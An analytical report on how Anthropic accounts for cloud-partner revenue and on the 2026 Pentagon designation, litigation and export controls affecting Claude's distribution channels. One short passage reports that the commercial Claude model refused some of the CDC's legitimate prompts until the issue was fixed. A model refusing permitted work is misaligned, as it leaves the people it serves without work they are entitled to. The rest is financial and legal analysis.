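| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cost of running the model | $15 | $15 |
| Channel fee recorded as an expense | $16 | None |
| Amount left | $69 | $69 |
| Share of revenue left after the cost of running the model | 85% | 82% |

The developer keeps $69 under either method. But the gross method gives it higher revenue and a higher margin in the last row, because the fee does not count as a cost of running the model. Anthropic records its partner fees under sales and marketing. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic had 66 cents of each dollar left after subtracting that spending too, which gives a better idea of what it earns from sales through other companies.

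Whether a developer reports gross or net revenue from a sale depends on whether it is the principal or an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the test is who controls the relationship with the client and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers itself the principal and uses gross reporting, while OpenAI records only its own share of some sales through partners such as Microsoft.

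Anthropic argues that it sets the prices and delivers the service. The Bedrock contracts partly support this, since they name Anthropic as the seller, but AWS runs the model and bills the customer. OpenAI has a weaker claim to be the principal on Microsoft Foundry, where Microsoft runs the models under its own usage rules. Both developers could therefore be following the accounting rules. McKenna told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

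OpenAI has told investors that gross reporting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to Reuters. The difference would be only about $351 million based on the 2025 figures but could be as much as $2.8 billion based on those for the first half of 2026, so OpenAI's claim is more accurate for 2026.

The same change affects a comparison that Axios made in September, before the public filing. Anthropic expected its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) to pass $65 billion in 2026, while OpenAI expected to pass $40 billion. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would cut Anthropic's figure by 6 to 10%, leaving it $19 billion to $21 billion ahead. That estimate fits 2025, when fees were just under 8% of revenue. If fees were 17%, as in the first half of 2026, net reporting would cut Anthropic's $65 billion to about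 $54 billion and its lead to about $14 billion.

Net reporting would also make Anthropic seem less dependent on the clouds. Subtracting Reuters' estimate of the fees lowers the clouds' share of its 2025 revenue from 47% to 43%. If all the partner fees in the first half of 2026 went to the clouds, subtracting them would lower the share for that period from 48% to about 38%. The clouds' share, which rose slightly between the two periods on a gross basis, may therefore have fallen on a net basis.

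For each dollar of sales through a cloud partner, OpenAI counted about 20 cents as revenue and Anthropic counted the whole dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Accounting alone can't explain the gap. A developer that paid a 16% fee and reported net revenue would still count 84 cents, so OpenAI received a much smaller share of what the customer paid.

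In April 2026 Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. If that applies to everything Microsoft sells on Foundry, a hospital could spend $100 there on an OpenAI model without adding to OpenAI's revenue. A ranking of channels by OpenAI's revenue could then leave out Foundry, even if it handled many requests.

### How much a study of direct channels could miss

The Economic Index sampled API use only from Anthropic's own API, so it left out use through cloud platforms. The 2025 revenue figures show roughly how large that omission was. If all the cloud sales were metered, they made up $2.16 billion of the $3.8 billion that Anthropic earned from metered access, or 57%.

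This could change the results. The study found that customers handed over the whole task in 77% of exchanges on the direct API. Suppose each channel's share of revenue roughly matched its share of use. The overall figure would then be 67% if the figure on the clouds was 60%, and 84% if it was 90%. If the cloud figure could be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall figure could be anything from 33% to 90%. The extremes are unlikely, because businesses build similar software on both kinds of channel, but large companies with strict data rules are more likely to buy through a cloud and may use Claude differently.

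However, a channel's share of revenue can be quite different from its share of use. People on free accounts bring in no revenue, and they use Claude mainly on Anthropic's own channels. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access accounted for at most $640 million of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.38 billion for paying customers.

Those estimates allow a rough correction. If the $2.38 billion includes Claude sold through the clouds, and each dollar of sales requires the same computing on every channel, the clouds would account for 48% of the computing for paying customers, or about $1.14 billion. Including computing for free users raises the total to $3.02 billion and lowers the clouds' share to 38%. A study of all Anthropic's direct channels would therefore miss between 38% and 48% of use, depending on the amount of free use.

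The second assumption is the weaker one. A subscriber pays the same whether they use Claude once a month or all day, so a dollar of subscription revenue can involve much more computing than a dollar of metered sales. Prices also vary between models. $1 million buys 100 billion tokens at $10 per million tokens, but a trillion at $1 per million. Cloud customers' share of tokens would be lower than their share of revenue if they tended to choose expensive models, and higher if they used cheap models for large volumes of routine work.

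Counting requests could give yet another result. In the earlier invented example illustrating the Foundation Model Transparency Index's ranking rule, the cloud marketplace accounted for 47% of customers' spending but only 26% of requests. Anthropic's real figures could differ by as much, in either direction.

The ChatGPT study had a wider gap because it left out OpenAI's own API and business accounts as well as Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models. Even complete revenue figures from OpenAI might not help much in estimating the gap's size, since OpenAI counted as revenue only a fraction of what Microsoft's customers paid. For a better estimate, Microsoft would have to publish how many requests it handled for OpenAI's models.

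### Two Chinese prospectuses

Other developers have broken down their revenue in different ways. The Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax both published prospectuses before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Zhipu reported revenue from models installed on customers' own premises separately from revenue from models it offered through the cloud. Installations brought in about 85% of the total in the first half of 2025. An installed model may run for years on machines that Zhipu can't observe, so most of its revenue came from the kind of access that is hardest for a developer to measure. The price of an installation may also depend very little on how often the customer uses it.

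MiniMax reported its revenue by product. Its own apps, including the companion chatbot Talkie and the video generator Hailuo, brought in about 71% of the total in the first nine months of 2025. The rest came from its API platform and other services for businesses.

These percentages can't be ranked against Anthropic's because the three companies divide their figures differently. Zhipu divides them by where the model runs, MiniMax by product, and Anthropic by whether a cloud company made the sale. If a Chinese hospital bought an installed model from Zhipu through a local software dealer, Zhipu would count the sale as an installation, and its figures would not show the dealer's part. To compare how much the three companies depend on resellers, an investor would need each of them to report revenue by the company that made the sale.

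### Why investors got the figures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is voluntary, and the only penalty for leaving out the size of a channel is a lower score. A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement, and investors can sue if the statement contains a serious falsehood or leaves out something important. An investor valuing Anthropic would want to know that nearly half of its sales depended on a few companies that also competed with it.

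The three cloud companies that sell Claude also supply Anthropic with computing. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly over the terms of the contracts, that is about $33 billion a year. The three clouds' sales of Claude in the first half of 2026 came to $7.8 billion before fees, or about $16 billion a year at the same pace. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic can leave these deals only in limited circumstances, such as a serious breach that the supplier fails to fix. If one of the companies stopped selling Claude, Anthropic could lose the revenue and still owe the money for computing.

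The threat of lawsuits makes the revenue figures more trustworthy than voluntary statements, but the prospectus has a warning on its cover that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. Axios expected the SEC's correspondence with Anthropic to become public as part of the listing process. The letters could show why Anthropic considers itself the principal in cloud sales, which would help readers decide how far to trust comparisons with OpenAI.

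Companies often object that publishing figures for their channels would weaken them in negotiations. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they can publish at least a total. Amazon knows how much Claude it sells, so it can now work out its own share of Anthropic's revenue. The 2025 figure covers only Amazon and Google, so each can subtract its own sales to find the other's. The 2026 figure also includes Microsoft, so each company can find only the combined sales of the other two. A rival developer can't separate the clouds' sales in either year. The biggest share offering ever went ahead despite the disclosure, but this doesn't show whether the cloud companies have since asked for better terms.

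Investors get these figures only when a developer decides to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so it has not yet had to publish a comparable account of its sales. Securities disclosure rules also cover what could affect the value of the shares, so a developer can meet them with revenue totals and a list of risks, without reporting how many requests each cloud handles or which company keeps the logs. A hospital trying to trace a dangerous answer about two drugs would still have to ask its software supplier who has the logs.

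## 2025 to 2026: restrictions on a model and the channels they reach

Most of the authorities that acted against DeepSeek in 2025 named particular channels, such as its app. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from military work, and the Commerce Department later restricted foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Because the government had named the company and then two models, resellers and customers had to work out which services they needed to change. Anthropic has also set its own limits on who may use Claude. If knowing a model's channels helps oversight, it should have helped people apply these restrictions or check that they worked.

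### How Claude reached the military

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, largely through other companies. That November, Anthropic partnered with AWS and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for the military, according to Open's *The Claude War*. The military came to use Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supports intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic was the only company whose AI system could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

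Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partners' platforms. According to U.S. District Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic supplies a model to the department or its main contractor, and cloud companies and the department test it before use. After that, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

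Anthropic's usage policy for the department banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only the contract enforced those bans. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company did not object to that use.

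The version of Claude varied among civilian agencies. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A list of distribution channels showing only that the agency got Claude through a partner would not have explained why the model refused requests that Claude Gov might have answered.

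### Which sales the orders covered

The department wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic would not give up its two bans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a much wider ban in a post on X. In early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain contracts.

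The table applies the main measures to a cloud company that sells computing to the military and also sells Claude to the hospital.

| Measure | What it banned | Could the cloud company still sell Claude to the hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | Yes |
| Hegseth's post | Any commercial activity with Anthropic by the military's contractors, suppliers or partners | Not if read literally |
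| Formal designation under the first statute | Anthropic's products in contracts for national security systems | Yes |
| The department's removal memo | Anthropic's products on the department's systems and in work under its contracts | Yes |

Hegseth's post could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing its military customers. Amazon and Google both work for the military, and Anthropic relied on them for computing and nearly half of its 2025 revenue. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed a ban on all commercial activity, but Hegseth had not withdrawn the ban by late August.

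### What resellers told their customers

Anthropic argued from the start that a supply chain risk designation could not affect how contractors used Claude for customers other than the Defense Department, according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Microsoft's lawyers agreed, and Google also supported this narrow reading, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a 'Supply Chain Risk.'* (2026). Microsoft kept Claude in Microsoft 365, GitHub and Foundry for everyone except the Defense Department, Parameter reported. Amazon had not issued a statement at that point, so Bedrock's customers had less information.

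These statements reassured ordinary businesses, but a defence contractor also needed to know whether its military work involved Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Four technology associations described the problem to Lin's court in a brief supporting Anthropic (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Their members had to establish whether Claude played any part in performing a defence contract, including in writing or testing software. The associations said members often could not tell whether Claude had helped write a particular line of code. The removal memo gave members 180 days to confirm compliance, but the associations said the department was asking some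 contractors to start within days or weeks. Replacing Claude could take six months or more.

In June, the associations also asked whether a cloud company that hosts Claude alongside dozens of other models counted as a military "partner" and, if so, whether it could still host Claude for customers with no connection to the government. Microsoft had decided three months earlier that it could keep hosting Claude for such customers. A reseller can tell customers how it interprets an order, but its interpretation does not bind the department.

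Suppose the hospital treats soldiers under a Defense Department contract. To find out whether the restrictions affect that work, it would have to ask the supplier of its record-keeping software whether the software sends questions to Claude and whether the supplier's engineers used Claude to write it. The hospital could learn from Anthropic's public list of channels that Claude is available on Bedrock, but not whether its supplier uses it there.

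The public learned who had stopped using Claude mostly from announcements and from documents in the lawsuit. The Treasury announced its decision. State Department staff were told in internal messages to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor, and these became public only because the government filed its records in court.

By June the Defense Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. Outsiders could not check that figure without knowing what the department counted as a workflow. The figure also does not show how much use remained, because one workflow could handle far more requests than another.

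### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The first statute is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and Lin found no good reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The department could still lawfully choose another supplier.

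The second designation is still in force. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it two to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system might not work when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

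The courts gave different weight to who runs the model. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot access Claude Gov once the department has it, and the government no longer disputed this. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply an altered update.

The risk that the appeals court raised exists in principle, because a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But it would apply to any developer of a closed model, and Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic was more likely than others to tamper with a model. To assess the risk, an official would need to know who tests and installs each update, and the channel's name does not show that.

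On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

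For now, contractors have to follow the designation that is still in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology and to check exactly what a customer is asking them to certify. Contractors can find direct purchases of Claude in their own bills, but for software bought from another company, they have to rely on what that company tells them.

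### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a public version of Mythos with cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model. The government saw a risk that foreign military intelligence services could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A person close to Anthropic told the newspaper that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

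US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to technology as an export, even inside the United States. The letter therefore covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all users, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains. Excluding only foreigners would have been hard, because neither an API key nor a Bedrock account shows the nationality of a doctor using the hospital's program.

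The letter's effect on resellers is less clear. Lutnick sent it to Anthropic, but AWS and Google run some of the services that sell Claude. Mayer Brown warned that controlling access to models, as well as the models themselves, created uncertainty for cloud companies. The Harvard essay points out that lawyers had not settled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export at all. If it is, the next question is whether Anthropic or the cloud company is the exporter. The withdrawal made that question less urgent, but it would have needed an answer under a licence that allowed some sales.

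The public also had trouble finding out what the order covered. It was a letter of the kind the Commerce Department uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a general rule. At first people had only Anthropic's description of it, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relied on press reports to infer its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later, Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) that the order seemed to be a significant new use of export controls.

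Lutnick relaxed the controls in late June. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a new letter, to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption depended on the customer rather than the channel, so a cloud company selling Mythos would have had to check each buyer against the annex, and an unlisted buyer could not have got access by switching from Bedrock to Google.

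On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

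### Anthropic's own restrictions

Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in some countries, including China, but a Chinese company could still buy access through a subsidiary abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic began excluding any business, wherever it operates, if companies headquartered in an unsupported region own more than half of it, directly or indirectly.

This rule can bind cloud customers by contract, since those on Bedrock also accept Anthropic's terms. Enforcing it is harder, because a billing address does not show who owns a business. If a Shanghai company owned 60% of a firm in Singapore, AWS would need the firm's ownership records to know that the firm was ineligible. Anthropic could make some of these checks itself on Foundry, where it receives customers' contact details. The contracts do not show how thoroughly anyone checks. Unauthorised resale makes the rule even harder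 to enforce, because the account holder may not be the real user.

Anthropic restricted Mythos by choosing which customers could use it. The company had warned about the model's hacking abilities, and on 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic briefed government officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave government partners access.

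One of the reported users was the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the NSA began deploying Mythos around mid-April, while the department's second designation of Anthropic was in force. Anyone who inferred from the designation that the NSA had stopped using Anthropic's models would have been wrong. A public list of channels might not have corrected that error, because even the Foundation Model Transparency Index lets developers omit secret government contracts.

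Cloud companies' access checks for Mythos, such as Bedrock's verification and Google's safety addendum, cover only the account holder. If an approved software company built Mythos into a product for 1,000 hospitals, the cloud company would have checked only the software company, and the number of people using the model would depend on what the software company's contract allowed.

### When a list of channels would have helped

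A list of channels would have been most useful while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn. Anyone checking the withdrawal would have had to try the models on Anthropic's own services and on each cloud that sold them. Because Anthropic had cut off everyone, a response from either model on any channel would have shown that the withdrawal was incomplete. This test would not have worked if only foreigners had lost access, because the result would have depended on who ran it.

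Revenue by channel would have shown people that Hegseth's ban threatened the whole company, not just its defence business. The names of the channels would have suggested this threat but not its scale, which investors learned only months later.

A list of channels would have helped defence contractors less. If Anthropic had named Palantir's platform, they would have known one place to look, but the designation applied to particular contracts and to indirect uses of Claude, which only their own suppliers could tell them about. The regional rule also depends on information that such a list doesn't contain, in this case ownership records.

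Logs would have mattered most if the Defense Department had broken Anthropic's rules. Anthropic could not see the prompts or the risk scores, so it could not have proved whether the department had used Claude for mass surveillance. The department and its contractors would have held any evidence that was kept.
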